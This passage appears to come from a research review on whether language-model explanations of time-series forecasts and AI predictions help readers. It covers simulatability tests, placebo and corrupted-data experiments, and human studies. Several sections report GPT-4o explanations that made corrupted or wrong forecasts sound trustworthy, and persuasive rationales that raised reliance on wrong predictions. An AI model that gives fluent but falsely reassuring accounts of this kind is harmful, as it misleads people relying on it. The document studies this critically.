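2 × |forecast − prediction| / (|forecast| + |prediction|)

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and at most 2. If the forecast is 100 and the reader predicts 80, the error is 40/180, or 0.22.

The table gives the results for yearly tourism data and DeepAR, a forecaster based on a neural network.

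| What the reader received with the history | Error, original series | Error, new series |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.455 | 0.487 |
| Explanation of a random forecast | 0.341 | 0.287 |
| Explanation of the right forecast | 0.291 | 0.205 |
| Instruction to predict a constant value | 1.44 | 2.00 |

The right explanation gave the lowest error, but most of the improvement did not depend on explaining the right forecast. On the original series, the right explanation reduced the error by 0.164, and the explanation of a random forecast reduced it by 0.114, about 70% as much. The proportion was almost the same on the new series.

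This is probably because the writing model analyses the history for trends, cycles and changes in variability before it interprets a forecast, and that analysis would help anyone who had to continue the series. Comparing only the first and third rows would have made the whole gain appear to come from the explanation of DeepAR's forecast.

The size of the gain also depends on the reader. On another dataset, explanations reduced Llama 3's error in predicting DeepAR's forecasts from 0.190 to 0.183, and GPT-4's from 0.467 to 0.137. Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4 because the test requires a reader that can benefit from explanations. That choice makes sense for comparing explanations with each other, but it makes GPT-4's gain a poor estimate of other readers' gains.

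Aksu and colleagues also conclude that explanations give more insight into simple statistical forecasters than into neural ones, because readers ended up with smaller errors on the statistical ones. But those forecasters may just be easier to predict. On the original tourism series, explanations reduced the error by 0.143 for Moirai, a large neural forecaster, and by only 0.075 for ARIMA, a classical statistical one.

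### Explanations that give away the forecast

An explanation that lists the forecast's values could get a perfect score for direct simulatability, because the reader could copy them without learning anything about why the model produced them. To guard against this, Aksu and colleagues told the model writing the explanations not to use specific data points or numbers. A model then turned each explanation into a "forecast tip" of two or three sentences, and the reader saw only the tip.

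An explanation can still reveal the shape of the forecast. In one example, a series ends with a sharp decline and ARIMA forecasts a flat line. Without an explanation, the reader predicted that the decline would continue and had an error of 1.04. The error fell to 0.04 with an explanation that described a stabilisation and a "rather flat" trajectory. Aksu and colleagues attribute the flat line to ARIMA's assumption that the data are stationary, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same over time, but the reader could predict the flat line from the description alone.

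Synthetic simulatability gives no advantage to an explanation that lists the original values, since they are of no use on a new series. It is less effective at screening out explanations that describe shape, because GPT-4 builds the new series to match the explanation, including its description of the final steps. If the explanation describes a series that levels off, the new series will probably level off too, and the forecaster is likely to continue that pattern. A stricter test would use new series chosen by someone who had not seen the explanation.

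High simulatability shows that an explanation contains information about the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes why the model produced that output.

### Replacing the model reader with people

Aksu and colleagues checked their measures in a two-part human study. They selected 20 explanations that both measures had classified the same way, as useful or not useful.

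In the first part, people drew a forecast for each series without the explanation, then again with it. Explanations that the measures had classified as useful improved accuracy by 5%, and the others reduced it by 11%. Agreement between the measures and the effect on people's drawings was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.42). In the second part, people saw the forecast next to the explanation and judged whether the explanation was useful. Agreement between the measures and these judgments was higher (kappa 0.58).

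The automatic measures matched participants' opinions better than their performance. The second part may have been easier because participants could see the forecast and check whether the text described it. Everyone drew first without the explanation, so practice could account for the 5% improvement, but not for the 11% decline. The study used only explanations on which both measures agreed, which probably removed the harder cases, so kappa might be lower for explanations in general.

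### Five tests with 2,730 judgments

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen and colleagues, is the most extensive test of whether explanations of time-series forecasts improve a reader's decisions. It uses data from the household near Paris in their earlier study, with 60 test weeks from September 2009 to November 2010. XGBoost made the forecasts and SHAP supplied the attributions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every week's forecast, using a set-up that had produced explanations with high rubric scores.

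The two models that wrote the explanations also acted as the readers, instructed to behave like someone with limited knowledge of statistics. They answered a question about each forecast and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each reader saw both writers' explanations, so there are twice as many judgments with an explanation as without one.

| Test | What the reader had to do | Judgments | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
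|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error size | Estimate how far off the forecast is | 720 | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Placebo | The same, with some explanations from the wrong week | 600 | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Changed inputs | Predict how the forecast will respond to new inputs | 360 | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learning | Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 330 | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Reliability, normal weeks | Decide whether the forecast is reliable | 360 | 95.0% | 98.3% |
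| Reliability, corrupted weeks | The same | 360 | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the error-size test, readers judged whether a forecast's error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or 30% and over. With only the forecast and its inputs, they were right 35.8% of the time. They were right 41.7% of the time when also given attributions and statistics on XGBoost's typical error, and 39.2% when the explanation was added to these. These differences could all be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues call this test "forward simulatability", but it differs from the test in XForecast because the reader here already has the forecast and must judge how wrong it is.

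Predicting the size of XGBoost's error may have been close to impossible. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time. No group of readers did that well in either the error-size test or the placebo test. The prompt had warned them against a "safe" middle answer. The explanations may have been useless, or nothing in the data may show which weeks XGBoost will get wrong, in which case no explanation could help.

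The test with changed inputs is closer to simulatability. The researchers altered the three inputs with the largest attributions. They moved an earlier week's consumption up or down by 25%, the time of year by 13 weeks or the number of public holidays by two. They then ran XGBoost again, and readers predicted whether the new forecast would be more than 5% higher, more than 5% lower or about the same. Always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%. Readers scored above that without the explanation and 4.6 points higher with it, but the 4.6-point difference could be due to chance.

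In the learning test, readers studied the five preceding weeks with the true outcomes, then judged a new week that had no explanation. The conditions differed only in whether the five examples included explanations. Readers who had seen explanations were right somewhat more often, though the difference could again be due to chance, and they were no more confident.

### Explanations of the wrong week

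A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but no relevant content. Lukassen and colleagues made placebos by giving readers the explanation for a different week. If the wrong explanation helps readers as much as the right one, any benefit comes from something other than the content.

| Explanation | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
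| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The averages are consistent with that conclusion, but the evidence for it is thin. The right explanation raised confidence by 0.14 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.002). The wrong explanation raised it by 0.09, which is borderline (p = 0.051). The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12), but that does not establish that their effects are equal.

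In the error-size test, most of the rise in confidence came before readers saw the explanation. Average confidence was 3.33 with the inputs alone, 3.81 with attributions and error statistics, and 3.92 with the explanation as well. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Comparing the two tests also shows how noisy the accuracy figures are. As the paper describes the tests, readers who received everything had the same task, data and explanations in both, but they were right 39.2% of the time in one and 47.9% in the other. That gap of nearly nine points is larger than any effect of an explanation in the first four tests.

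### Accurate explanations of corrupted data

The fifth test produced the clearest result, a harmful one. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past consumption figures that XGBoost uses. Average consumption is about 177 kWh a week, but they set the previous week's figure to about 51 kWh in the colder part of the year, when heating normally raises consumption, and to about 328 kWh in the warmer part. They altered the figures for the six weeks before that in the same direction, reran XGBoost and SHAP, and had the language models write new explanations.

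Readers then decided whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged 30% of the corrupted weeks as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one.

An explanation could have this effect without containing an error. If the false figure of 51 kWh lowers the forecast, SHAP correctly attributes the drop to it. An explanation that repeats this is faithful to the attributions, which describe what XGBoost did with its inputs. But a sentence such as "low consumption last week reduced the forecast" makes an impossible input sound like an ordinary reason. Lukassen and colleagues report that the writing models described the misleading attributions as if they made sense, instead of pointing out that 51 kWh is very odd for a French winter.

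An explanation can also give false reassurance when nobody has corrupted anything. In a published example with data from November 2009, XGBoost forecasts that a household will use 175.44 kWh. GPT-4o accurately reports the main attributions and XGBoost's past errors, then advises that the user "can reasonably trust the prediction" within about 25 kWh. The household used 208.20 kWh, nearly 33 kWh more than forecast.

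Lukassen and colleagues describe the fifth result as a reduced ability to flag unreliable forecasts. The figures fit another reading about as well, which is that explanations made readers more willing to accept any forecast. Readers also flagged fewer normal weeks when they had an explanation, 1.7% instead of 5%. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

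d′ = z(share of corrupted weeks flagged) − z(share of normal weeks flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Without explanations, d′ is −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12. With them, it is −1.04 + 2.13 = 1.09, almost the same. The calculation is rough because readers flagged only ten normal weeks in total. The practical harm is the same under either interpretation, because readers flagged half as many corrupted weeks when they had explanations.

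A simple range check would have flagged every corrupted week, because the false figures for the previous week were about 20% below the lowest value on record or 20% above the highest. Lukassen and colleagues suggest putting a warning of this kind before the explanation and separate from it, where fluent prose can't obscure it.

### What the missing gains leave open

The first four tests found no detectable benefit, but this doesn't show that there is none. For the learning test, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.75 to 4.61, so explanations could have reduced the odds of a correct answer by a quarter or made them more than four times as high. For the changed inputs, the interval is 0.79 to 2.37. Lukassen and colleagues would call an effect practically zero only if 95% of the probability lay in a narrow band around no effect. In the error-size test, only 34.8% lay in that band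 when they compared readers who had everything with readers who had only the inputs.

The choice of readers also removes the most likely benefit of putting attributions into words, which is to help people who can't interpret a table of SHAP values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can interpret one. The researchers gave them the table both with and without the explanation, so that the explanation wouldn't supply extra data. But the tests then measure only what a paraphrase adds for a reader who already understands the original. A householder might gain more from the explanation, or might be more easily reassured by it.

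The results also all come from one house, one forecaster and one way of corrupting the data. A gradual drift in consumption would be harder to notice than a week at 51 kWh, with or without an explanation.

### Invented reasons for Eurovision results

Researchers have also given people explanations unconnected to the model's reasoning. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge ten songs from past Eurovision Song Contests, each of which had come first or last. Participants made their own choices, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system and could change their minds. The researchers chose the predictions so that half were right.

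Half of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction. To generate it, the researchers gave ChatGPT a randomly chosen line of the lyrics and falsely told it that this line had influenced the prediction most. They call these explanations "bogus" because the text sounds plausible but is not at all faithful.

| | Prediction only | With bogus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 8% | 8% |
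| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Median trust, −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The explanations did not make people follow the AI more often, but people who saw them reported slightly more trust in it. None of these differences was significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may be why so few switched. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who see a recommendation before forming a view.

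The study by Spillner and colleagues is more informative about whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation. Participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. Most of those who commented on plausibility found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, though one person noticed that individually plausible explanations contradicted one another.

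### People deciding with model-written explanations

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have compared people's decisions with and without language-model explanations. None of them used time series, but they tested human readers, which *Quality Without Usefulness* did not.

The study with the most participants, 320, was *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

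The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), whatever their style. They did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), and people given neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people given only the prediction. Extreme persuasion had less effect on this than the neutral style, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. It also slowed their decisions.

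More reliance on an AI that is usually right ought to improve accuracy, unless the extra reliance falls mainly on its mistakes. With two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − r₂)

where p is the share of AI predictions that are right, r₁ is how often the person follows right predictions and r₂ is how often the person follows wrong ones. Suppose that p is 0.7 and that someone follows 90% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. If an explanation raises those rates to 93% and 67%, accuracy is still 0.75, because each wrong prediction that the person now accepts cancels out a right one. Marusich and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, with much of the additional reliance on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirming.

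Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, reached a similar result with photographs of dogs. Participants identified breeds using an AI system's prediction and a heat map showing which parts of the photograph had influenced it. Adding an explanation by GPT-4o made them more confident and more likely to accept wrong predictions, without improving overall accuracy.

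The same concern arises in medicine. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin. The results suggest that adding an explanation to an AI recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations.

### An experiment with several versions

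Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* on the technology news site iStart, described an experiment in which explanations made 228 evaluators of innovation proposals more likely to defer to an AI system, even when it was wrong. The number of evaluators and the setting match those of a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

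The evaluators screened 48 proposals for a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social innovation. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and a written rationale for it.

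Lane and colleagues found that, over 3,002 decisions, people with AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Rationales increased reliance on the AI but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone. Rationales that were persuasive or consistent across the judging criteria drove the agreement.

The versions differ on whether people did better with AI that gave rationales than with no AI. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI assistance outperformed people working alone. In the passages that Wright quotes, only recommendations without rationales led to an improvement, so these passages probably come from a later version with a revised analysis. According to the same passages, rationales led people to reject more proposals that should have advanced. An expert panel decided which proposals those were, so the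 study measures agreement with experts, not whether the ideas later succeeded. In both versions, adding rationales to recommendations increased compliance but did not improve decisions.

### Explaining only the reliable alerts

If fluent explanations make weak predictions more convincing, a system could explain only the predictions with good evidence behind them. *Should LLMs Explain Every Time-Series Alert?* (2026) tests this for systems that raise an alert when data looks abnormal. Before a language model writes anything, a rule decides whether the alert qualifies for an explanation, using three signals from the detector: how extreme the anomaly score is, how far it exceeds the threshold, and whether the evidence is concentrated in a few of the measured variables.

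On a dataset of server measurements, only 12.5% of all alerts were real. A strict rule selected about 1% of the alerts, and 51.2% of those were real. Out of 10,000 alerts, 1,250 would be real, and the rule would choose 110 for explanation, about 56 of them real. An operator would read about 54 convincing explanations of false alarms instead of 8,750, but would have no explanation for nearly 1,200 real problems.

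The improvement was also unstable. When the researchers split the servers into validation and test groups in five ways, an average of only 16.9% of the selected alerts were real, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The best split reached 36.5%. A rule tuned on one group of servers may therefore help little on another.

The study also tried the simpler approach of letting the language model decide whether an alert deserves an explanation. It found that the four DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested were too permissive and that their decisions depended on the wording of the prompt. The model readers in the electricity study were also permissive, accepting 70% of the corrupted weeks as reliable before they had seen any explanation.
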